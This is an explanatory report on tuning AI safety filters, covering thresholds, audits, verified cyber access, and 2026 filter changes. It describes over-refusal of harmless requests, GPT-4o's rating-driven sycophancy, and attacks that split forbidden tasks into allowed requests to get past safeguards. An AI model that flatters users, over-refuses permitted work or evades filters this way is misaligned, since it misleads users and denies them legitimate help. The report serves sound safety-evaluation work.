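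The last step before release is a trial on live traffic, starting with a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month. A shadow deployment shows how many blocks a change would remove and can reveal faults that didn't appear in the test data, but not how people would react, because users still get the old filter's decisions.

The company can then give the new threshold to a small share of users. A trial on 10% of the biology traffic would let through about 90 more requests a week. If 0.1% of them were harmful, the company would expect one harmful request in about 11 weeks, so engineers can learn little about rare harm from a short trial with no incidents. They are more likely to catch large mistakes, such as accidentally applying the threshold to every subject.

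Once the new threshold is released, the filter stops blocking requests that score between the old threshold and the new one. Auditors need to sample these requests as well as the blocked ones, or they won't see whether attackers have started sending requests in that range.

### Choosing a remedy

Moving the threshold is only one way to respond to wrongful blocks. The best response depends on whether the blocks share a subject, a range of scores or a mistake in the classifier.

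| Remedy | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Move one threshold | Wrongful blocks just above the threshold in every subject | Loosens dangerous subjects along with safe ones |
| Set thresholds by subject | Subjects with different harm rates or costs | Each subject needs its own audit and harmful test set |
| Retrain the classifier | Harmless requests with very high scores | Can change decisions in subjects nobody complained about |
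| Use a fallback | Harmless requests that a weaker model can answer well | Gives little help to users with difficult tasks |
| Add a second check | Requests that a quick classifier finds doubtful | Adds cost or delay, and the second check also makes errors |

#### One threshold or several

A single threshold is easy to change and to change back, but it makes sense only if a given score indicates roughly the same chance of harm in every subject. A score of 0.92 might indicate a 0.01% chance of harm for a question about hospital doses and a 2% chance for one about growing a pathogen.

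The harm a mistake does also differs between subjects, just as approving a fraudulent payment in Elkan's credit card example costs the bank the amount of that payment. If the worst likely result in some subject is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off there is 1%, and an audit needs only 299 clean cases instead of about 3,000.

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, 2022) describes moderation services that give platforms separate scores for things such as weapons, rude gestures and underage people. Son's method searches for the combination of thresholds that best fits a platform's own policy, and it performed better than existing methods. If an AI company uses separate thresholds, however, attackers can disguise a request as one about a subject with a more lenient threshold, for example by presenting a question about a toxin as a cooking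 question.

#### Retraining

If harmless requests score higher than many harmful ones, engineers should retrain the filter instead of changing the threshold. Changes to a filter can have a large effect. Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. After retraining, engineers can't reuse the old audit of a score band, because the same request may now have a different score.

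Some filters are general language models that follow written instructions and return only "block" or "allow". They have no threshold to adjust, but engineers can change what they block by rewriting the instructions. Jawad and colleagues built a system that does this automatically and repeatedly. When the instructions miss too many attacks, the system rewrites them to catch more. Otherwise, it rewrites them to allow more harmless requests. It also limits how much the rewriting process can learn from the final test set, because the instructions could otherwise pass the test without stopping new attacks.

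#### Cheaper blocks

A fallback may make a wrongful block less disruptive, though it doesn't correct the filter's decision. Anthropic handles blocked requests differently depending on the type of filter. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, for instance, a request flagged for cybersecurity can go to the older Opus 4.8.

If a fallback makes a wrongful block half as bad and a missed harm stays as bad as before, the cost rule lowers the cut-off from 0.1% to 0.05%, which gives the company a reason to block more requests. That may be sensible on average, but a researcher whose task only the stronger model can do would face more blocks, each as bad as before.

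#### A second check

The cost rule assumes that the company must block or answer immediately, but the company could also run a slower check first. For a request at the 0.1% cut-off, a perfect check would save almost the full cost of a wrongful block, so it is worth using if it costs less than that. For a request with a 0.01% chance of harm, which the company would otherwise answer, it would save only a tenth as much.

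In practice, a second check will miss some harmful requests. Suppose it wrongly clears 1% of them. For requests at the cut-off, the average harm from these errors is equivalent to 0.01 wrongful blocks per request, but for requests with a 5% chance of harm, it is equivalent to 0.5. A second check therefore works best on requests not far above the cut-off, and the company may prefer to keep blocking more dangerous requests.

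Automated second checks can require little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which sends only suspicious traffic to its second classifier, needed 3.5% of the extra computing power that Anthropic's older filter used. Running one large classifier on everything needed 150% of that amount. The two-stage system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, with one found in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the large classifier. These counts are too small to show which system was safer, but they give no sign that using less computing power weakened the protection.

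### Meta's constantly changing scores

In the early 2020s, Meta developed a system that corrected its classifiers' scores every five minutes. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how it ranked Facebook and Instagram posts for human review. The system predates current AI filters and didn't set a blocking threshold, but it addressed a similar problem.

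Meta had many classifiers for different violations, and their scores weren't comparable. The system divided each classifier's scores into bands and used reviewers' decisions to estimate how severe the posts in each band were. It then rescaled the scores and gave priority to posts that seemed likely to be severe violations and to reach many people. Newer decisions counted more because users kept changing how they broke the rules.

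The system learned a post's true severity only if a reviewer looked at it. If it had always sent reviewers the highest-scoring posts, it could have kept underestimating a classifier that they rarely checked. Meta therefore used a bandit algorithm, which sometimes chooses an uncertain option to learn more about it. The system temporarily raised the priority of bands with few reviewed posts. An AI company could similarly use part of its audit to check poorly understood bands, including some below the blocking threshold.

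The engineers first tried settings in a simulator that used the previous 30 days of data. They then ran a live comparison in August 2021, in which reviewers handled about 1.2 million posts chosen by the old system and 960,000 chosen by the new one. With the same number of reviewers, the new system scored 13% higher on Meta's main measure, which combined the severity of violations with the number of people likely to see them. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%.

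That measure didn't count harmless posts that reviewers wrongly removed, so the result doesn't show whether the system was fairer to users. An AI company that copied the system would need to count both kinds of error. But it would gain some protection against false complaints, because the scores changed in response to reviewers' decisions, not users' votes.

Later research has tried to balance several goals at once. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats moderation as a feedback loop that combines different measures and adjusts them as conditions change. Its method had the lowest overall losses in two sets of simulations, though simulated users may be easier to predict than real attackers.

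### Verified access

The same request can fall above or below the cut-off depending on who sends it. Suppose 2% of requests for a working exploit from the general public are harmful, but only 0.005% of those from verified penetration testers are. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the company should block the public's requests and answer the testers'. Verified access in effect gives checked users a separate threshold, which lets a company take account of who is asking when the text of the request can't prove it.

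Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two, called Blue and Red, according to OpenAI.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Paid plans only |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
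| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Malware analysis, incident response, testing of patches | Organisations and adults applying as individuals | Standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

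#### How the checks work

Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand.

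Both companies try to stop attackers from using a verified person's account. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant login methods and carry out background checks. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users must switch it on to get more lenient filters. A security team can then use those filters only for work that needs them.

Neither programme removes every filter. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that its filters may block some permitted work even after approval. Reports of these blocks are especially useful because the company already knows who the user is and what kind of work it has approved. However, they can't justify a looser threshold for everyone, because even 3,000 harmless requests from verified testers wouldn't show how often anonymous users make harmful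 ones.

#### Who is left out

Verified access works best for people with an established employer. A self-employed bug hunter, who finds flaws in companies' software for rewards, can get Defense Access but can't apply for the tier that covers exploit development. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers, which rules out a consultant working alone.

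At OpenAI, independent researchers can apply only for Daybreak's Blue tier, which doesn't loosen the cybersecurity filters on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if they pass all the checks, they face the same filters on that model as someone who never applied.

Neither company's published criteria exclude foreigners as such. But according to an earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic could therefore turn down a careful security team because of its government's powers. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about where dangerous capabilities might end up, but an applicant can do little to address them.

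Others can't or won't meet the general conditions. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and it normally requires users to let the company retain their data. A student may be unable to pay, while a researcher investigating a government's spyware may not want to link that work to a passport.

Mistakes in verification can be hard to correct too. In a help page from August 2026, OpenAI said that Daybreak verification didn't allow retries or appeals and that support staff couldn't override a result. On the same page, OpenAI apologised to individual Blue users who had lost access because of its own technical error, and asked them to apply again without promising to restore their access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which gives them a chance to send better evidence.

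These decisions can affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A large security firm with approval could take work from an equally competent smaller rival that is still waiting for a decision.

Verified access can even strengthen the case for blocking everyone else. Suppose a band contains 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, which puts the harm rate exactly at the 0.1% cut-off. If verified users take 6,000 of the harmless requests to their own tier, the remaining 4,000 still include all ten harmful ones, and the rate rises to 0.25%. Under its own cost rule, the company would now be right to block the whole band for the public. That would block the independent researchers who remained there, even though they were no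 more dangerous than before, because the harmless requests that had kept the rate down would have moved to the verified tier.

A company could reduce this problem by checking whether a user has permission for a particular job, as well as whether they belong to an organisation. For example, a bug hunter could show that a software maker had invited outsiders to test a product, and get looser filters for that product until the invitation ended.

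## Reports as test cases and training data

After correcting a wrongful block, a company can turn the report into a test case by storing the request with its agreed correct outcome. Engineers then run the request through every new version of the filter to check whether the block has returned. The company can also use confirmed reports to measure over-blocking or retrain the filter, but the results can be misleading because reported blocks aren't typical.

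### From report to test case

Suppose a developer reports that the filter blocked a request to fix a script that keeps crashing. The script encrypts a dental clinic's files every night and deletes the oldest backups. The policy allows debugging, but the filter's mistake is understandable because an attacker also encrypts files and shuts down backups in the ransomware tasks that Anthropic uses to test Fable 5.1's safeguards.

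Staff first replace the clinic's name, the server's address and any patients' details with invented ones. They then run the cleaned request through the filter version that blocked the original. If the blocking threshold is 0.90 and the score drops from 0.97 to 0.42, something they removed must have helped cause the block, perhaps a server address containing the word "payload". Staff then need an invented address with the same effect, or the test case won't reproduce the fault.

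A filter could pass a test on one sentence by learning that sentence. Staff therefore write harmless variants of the reported request and a harmful version that changes only what is needed to make it forbidden.

| Case | Request | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned report | Repair a job that encrypts a clinic's files and deletes its oldest backups | Allow |
| Harmless variant | The same request for a law firm, in Spanish | Allow |
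| Harmless variant | Explain how many old backups the job should keep | Allow |
| Harmful twin | Write a job that encrypts a clinic's files and deletes its backups so that it must pay for the key | Block |

Without the twin, a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a related method in which OpenAI builds some of its cybersecurity tests from traces of real use. OpenAI considers these tests much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones.

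A penetration tester and an intruder may type the same request, so a test case for that request has to include the user's level of access. The right outcome can be to block the request at one level and allow it at another. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on creating proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Daybreak Blue doesn't loosen the filters on the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

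A model's behavior also depends on the product it is used in. Anthropic found that, on a set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions it receives on Claude.ai.

Two reviewers should independently agree on the right outcome for each case, and staff should leave out cases that nobody can decide. Margin blocks need one label for what the policy allows and another for what the company currently wants the filter to do. At Fable 5's launch, the labels for "What is protein?" would have been "allowed" and "block for now". The first label alone would have made the test fail every day for a known reason, and the second alone would later have made an improved filter score worse.

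Finally, staff record the policy version. When Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code, any test case that expected such a search to be blocked became wrong. If each case includes the rule it depends on, staff can quickly find the outdated ones.

### Checking for old mistakes

A regression test checks whether a known mistake has returned. Companies already use such tests for the opposite error, failing to block harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. A company could likewise rerun requests that it has confirmed were wrongly blocked.

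It needs to do this for every new model, because refusals can change a great deal between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports how often four models refused questions on a biology test or answered them only in a safe, limited way. The share ranged from 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The test covers the creation of biological threats, so many of these refusals may have been correct, but all four models were given the same questions.

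Regression tests can't show whether a new filter is better overall. Suppose an old and a new filter each wrongly block 1,000 out of a million harmless requests, and 400 of these requests are the same. If engineers build a test set from the old filter's mistakes, the old filter will fail all 1,000 cases and the new one only 400. The new filter will appear to have cut wrongful blocks by 60%, although it makes as many mistakes as the old one. The test set misses the new filter's other 600 mistakes because the old filter allowed those requests, so nobody reported them.

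OpenAI describes a similar effect in its jailbreak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of one set of attacks on high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly because it had instructed the attacking models to get past earlier versions of GPT, so the gap exaggerates how much safer Astra is in ordinary use. Astra's score is still impressive, especially since half the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied training data.

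### Measuring over-blocking with reported cases

A company might also use its collection of reported blocks as a benchmark, a test that produces an overall score. The company would then need to weight the reports to correct for unequal reporting rates.

In the invented example, the 124 valid reports consist of 14 on health, 50 on biology research and 60 on coding. Suppose a new filter allows 10% of the health cases, 60% of the biology cases and 80% of the coding cases. Without weights, it appears to have corrected

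(1.4 + 30 + 48) / 124 ≈ 64%

of wrongful blocks. But a random audit has shown that health accounts for 70% of all wrongful blocks, biology for 10% and coding for 20%. Weighting each subject by its real share gives

0.70 × 10% + 0.10 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 29%

The weighted score is much less precise than one would expect from 124 cases, because each health case now counts for five percentage points of the total and each coding case for a third of a point. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 124 cases contain about as much information as 28 cases drawn at random. The company could improve the benchmark more by adding health cases from its random audits than by collecting more complaints from programmers.

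The 14 health cases may also not be typical of wrongful blocks on health topics. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* says that users with moderate views may not give feedback. These cases could therefore be the most infuriating blocks, such as ones that interrupted an emergency.

### Keeping training examples apart

Engineers can add confirmed reports to the filter's training data as examples of harmless requests. They then need to test the filter on other cases, because it can do well on examples it was trained on without improving on anything else.

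Variants make it easy to mix training and test data by accident. Suppose staff write ten versions of each report and put a random fifth of all the versions in the test set. The chance that none of the other nine versions of a given test case is in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Staff should assign each report, with all its variants and its twin, either to training or to testing. They should also keep reports of the same fault together, since 50 reports of the "hello" block amount to one case.

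OpenAI tested the cybersecurity training of GPT-5.2-Codex on data that didn't overlap with the training set, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The model was slightly less helpful than before on both benign and high-risk dual-use requests, which a test on the training examples might have missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company could train a model to get better ratings from users, without using reviewers. OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

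During this kind of training, a model writes several answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

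The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Invented numbers show how a modest weight on ratings can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on ratings, the total rewards are

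- honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*;
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third, although the main signal still clearly favours honesty.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

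The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because thumbs ratings were one of their measures. A model trained to earn better ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts ratings, even if its answers have not improved.

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

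The episode doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. It also concerned the main model's answers rather than a safety filter. But a filter trained to avoid thumbs-downs would learn to allow harmful requests too, because people whose harmful requests are blocked have every reason to press thumbs-down. This could happen without an organised campaign to poison the feedback.

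### Improving on complaints while getting worse elsewhere

Even reviewed complaints can lead engineers to make a filter worse in some subjects. Suppose they retrain the invented filter on its valid reports, most of which concern coding and biology. The new filter gives lower scores to harmless requests in those subjects, but also to some harmful ones. To block those harmful requests again, the engineers lower the threshold for every subject, and the filter starts to block health questions that it used to allow.

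| Subject | Wrongful blocks before | Wrongful blocks after | Weekly reports before | Weekly reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions | 7,000 | 9,800 | 14 | 20 |
| Biology research | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 15 |
| Coding | 2,000 | 400 | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,500 | 124 | 47 |

If the new filter allows 70% of the old biology cases, 80% of the coding cases and none of the health cases, it resolves 83 of the 124 complaints. Weekly complaints also fall by 62%. The company would probably consider the filter a success, even though wrongful blocks have risen by 5%.

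#### A held-out set

The company can keep some reports out of training and tuning. A filter that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on these held-out reports. But they come from the same kinds of users as the other reports, so in this example they would also show an improvement of about two thirds. They can't show the harm to people with health questions, because those people rarely complain.

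#### A fresh random sample

A random audit of the new filter's blocks can reveal that harm. If the filter still makes 10,000 correct blocks, reviewers who judge 500 of its 20,500 blocks will find about 239 wrongful blocks of health requests. That gives an estimate of 9,800 for the week, with a 95% interval from about 8,900 to 10,700. The earlier audit's interval was 6,200 to 7,800, so the increase is clear. The audit needs a new sample because the old one contains only requests that the old filter blocked.

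An audit of this size couldn't confirm that the total had risen, since a change from 10,000 to 10,500 is within its margin of error. Running both filters on the same traffic is more sensitive, because reviewers can concentrate on requests where the two disagree. In the example, the new filter allows 2,300 harmless requests that the old one blocked and blocks 2,800 that the old one allowed, a net increase of 500 wrongful blocks. The logs show exactly how many requests only the old filter blocked and how many only the new one blocked, so reviewers only have to estimate what share of each group was harmless. Judging 200 requests from each group would take about 67 hours.

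#### A paired harmful set

The harmful twins show whether the filter has learned the relevant distinction or has only become more lenient about a subject. The company can count a pair as correct only if the filter allows the harmless request and blocks its twin. A filter that allows everything or blocks everything is right on half the individual requests but gets no pairs right. One that decides each request by a coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

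Testing with pairs of single requests can still miss some kinds of misuse. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and reported 11 possible ways past its safeguards. In ten of these, according to Anthropic, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that the policy allows individually. Four of the ten sessions ended in a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. Each individual request could have been a valid harmless test case, so the harmful set needs whole sequences of requests as well as single ones.

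### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's best-known tests of this kind are its Production Benchmarks, which use conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models scored so well on its earlier tests that further progress was hard to measure. It built the new benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

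The cases resemble a collection of complaints, but OpenAI doesn't say whether user reports helped it find them. The benchmarks check whether responses break OpenAI's rules, not whether refusals are wrongful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI also runs them without its separate safety filters, so they don't measure wrongful blocks by those filters.

OpenAI tests separately for over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. It plots each model's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the requests behind its safety comparison came from real use and from people hired or asked to attack the model, without mentioning complaints. Comparing safety with helpfulness is useful because a model can score well on safety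 by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI warns that some of the good jailbreak results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

An improvement across all subjects can hide a decline in one. On biology, OpenAI used a mixture of synthetic prompts, attacks and real traffic that it had kept out of training:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
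| Severe risk: safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use: safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign: no over-refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The share of benign requests that the model refused doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this change slight, and it is small compared with the gains in safety, but a biology student would be more likely to notice it.

Anthropic also tests the model separately from its filters. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, while its biology filter was blocking almost every biology question. The report could be accurate and still, on its own, give readers a poor idea of what a biologist could do with the product.

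For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the filters themselves. One comparison paired defensive searches for flaws in source code, which the filter should usually allow, with searches for flaws in compiled programs, which it should block. The filter on Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than the one on Fable 5. The filter on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did not block all the searches in compiled programs. If the test had left out these harmful searches, that filter's leniency could have been mistaken for accuracy.

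As in its test of defensive sessions, Anthropic took these cases from sampled traffic, not from complaints. Fable 5.1's filters also did so well on a broader set of harmful cybersecurity requests that the set can no longer show whether a later filter is better.

Anthropic encourages reports but discloses little about how it uses them. In its August announcement about retraining the biology filter, Anthropic said internal and external experts had advised it on the new rules, and it invited more feedback from users. It didn't say how many reports it had received or what it had done with them, so users can't tell whether a report became a test case, a training example or neither.

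### Tests written without user reports

Outside researchers usually can't see the complaints a company receives, so they write their own test questions or borrow existing ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used BioTIER's expert-written prompts to test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

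Refusals of benign requests therefore rose from 1% to 4.7%, a larger increase than in OpenAI's own test. The two tests use different prompts, and BioTIER also counts answers that avoid the substance of a question as refusals. Still, in both tests Astra was safer than its predecessor and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless biology requests.

A fixed set of test questions doesn't depend on who complains, and researchers can use it to compare several companies' models. However, it covers only the problems its writers thought of. Few people would have thought to test the word "hello", and a list of questions can't reproduce a block caused by something in a user's connected files. User reports are most valuable for finding such faults.

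Outside testers also have to record exactly what they tested. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives the version of Claude Code its author used and warns that Anthropic can change the filter on its own servers without changing the model. Two testers could therefore get different but accurate results from "Fable 5" a week apart.

### What the NIST framework asks for

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes (Measure 3.3). These processes should be "integrated into AI system evaluation metrics".

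The wording doesn't specify how to do this. A company could satisfy it by publishing a monthly count of appeals, which would reveal little about the filter, or by turning reviewed appeals into test cases. NIST's suggested actions are more helpful and include analysing the types, rates and results of appeals, measuring how many people take part, and finding out whether users know they can give feedback. A company that did all this would have much of the information it needs to weight its reports. In a neighbouring item, NIST suggests comparing users' feedback with internal measures of performance, which could expose a filter that does well in tests but badly in use.

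The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI, applies the framework to government agencies. It refers to "adjudicated feedback", which suggests that someone should judge a complaint before it affects the system's design. Whoever is responsible for an AI tool should also be able to promise that a person will see each complaint and that "repeated issues will change the system".

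Repeated reports are a reasonable sign that a fault is real, but a poor measure of how many people it affects. At the invented filter's reporting rates, 100 wrongful blocks on coding produce three reports, while it takes 1,500 wrongful blocks on health to produce the same number. An agency that waited for a third complaint before acting would, on average, let the health fault affect 15 times as many requests as the coding fault.

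## Claude Fable 5 and Codex in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model whose new filters blocked harmless work, and each asked users to report the mistakes. Anthropic greatly loosened Fable 5's biology filter within two months of launch. OpenAI began telling Codex users when their requests triggered a filter, but in late November it was still calibrating its cybersecurity safeguards.

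### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the filter because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8,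 and that it hoped to narrow the filters as soon as possible.

The company therefore knew in advance what biologists would complain about. The day after launch, *The Register* quoted Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, who had found that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. That block was probably a margin block, like the one on "What is protein?"

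Other early complaints were more informative. Mike Famulare reported blocks on "hello", which no rule about biology could explain. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also lists a GitHub issue from someone who wanted help editing the résumé of an application security architect, which only describes security work. OpenAI later closed tanwe's account after tanwe pasted in similar résumés, so two companies' systems may have had trouble with the same kind of text.

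*The Register* asked Anthropic how often the model refused requests and got no immediate answer. The only figure available was the one Anthropic gave at launch, that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. This doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions the filter blocked.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Users received no notice of it. Anthropic planned to make the answers to these requests less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or slightly adjusting its weights.

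Anthropic disclosed this in Fable 5's system card. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic:

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

The share would be smaller if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. But an effect that looks negligible across all customers could still have been serious for a few research groups.

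Those groups couldn't see the safeguard operating, so the objections came from people who had read the system card. Willison describes a "huge outcry". On June 10, a day after launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible.

The next day, Anthropic told developers that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company also asked for reports of mistaken flags through `/feedback` in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests. It wrote, "Your reports help us tune these classifiers."

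Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so the filter has to be broader. Users would also see the blocks for the first time, so a rise in complaints couldn't show how accurate the hidden version had been.

Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, so making the safeguard visible did not resolve his objection. Tuning it would not either, because he objects to the policy itself.

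Some users reported blocks in their replies to Anthropic's post. One asked the company to stop Fable 5 from choking on "its own suggestion to perform a /security-review". If the model proposed a security review and the filter then blocked it, engineers who tested only requests that users had thought of could easily have missed the fault. But the reply didn't include the session, so an engineer would have had to reconstruct what led to the block.

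### Withdrawal and a stricter cybersecurity filter

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique had only made Fable 5 do routine defensive work.

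Even so, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with this classifier and a much wider safety margin than any earlier model had at launch. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A programmer who reported a blocked debugging session in July was therefore describing a kind of mistake Anthropic had already accepted. The report could still have been useful if it showed which debugging tasks the filter misclassified as attacks.

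The cost rule helps explain the decision. By Anthropic's account, the requests that got through did little or no harm to anyone outside the company. But they led to Anthropic losing its best public model for 19 days, which made any similar miss far more damaging to the company. No wrongful block had done it comparable damage, so the rule gives a lower cut-off.

Anthropic also gave people who found jailbreaks a more elaborate reporting system. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor important channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It drafted a five-level severity scale based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find.

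The draft has no matching scale for wrongful blocks. Such a scale could rate each block by how many people it affects, how badly they need the answer and how well the fallback model can supply it. Staff could then compare a block on "hello" with a block on a toxicologist's work without relying on which user complained more loudly. Anthropic did invite comments on its cybersecurity safeguards by email and said the classifiers might change in response to feedback.

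### The August biology update

Anthropic announced the new biology filter on August 7. It had revised the filter over several weeks:

1. Staff rewrote the constitution, describing permitted uses in detail.
2. Experts from inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data based on the revised constitution.
4. They retrained the classifier.
5. They checked that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

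Anthropic credits experts with feedback on the rules. It mentions users' feedback only in the closing line, where it hopes they will "continue" to share it. This implies users had already sent some, but Anthropic doesn't attribute any particular change to them.

Reports could have helped most with the rules, by pointing out harmless uses that needed an exemption. Anthropic based the new training data on the constitution, so reports were probably not the main source of examples. Staff could also have used reported requests to check the retrained classifier.

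Anthropic said it kept business customers' traffic for 30 days partly to identify and reduce false positives. Staff could therefore have found blocked questions about lab results in those records, even if nobody had complained.

The update left professional biology largely blocked. Anthropic gives two examples of legitimate work that is hard to distinguish from an attacker's. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

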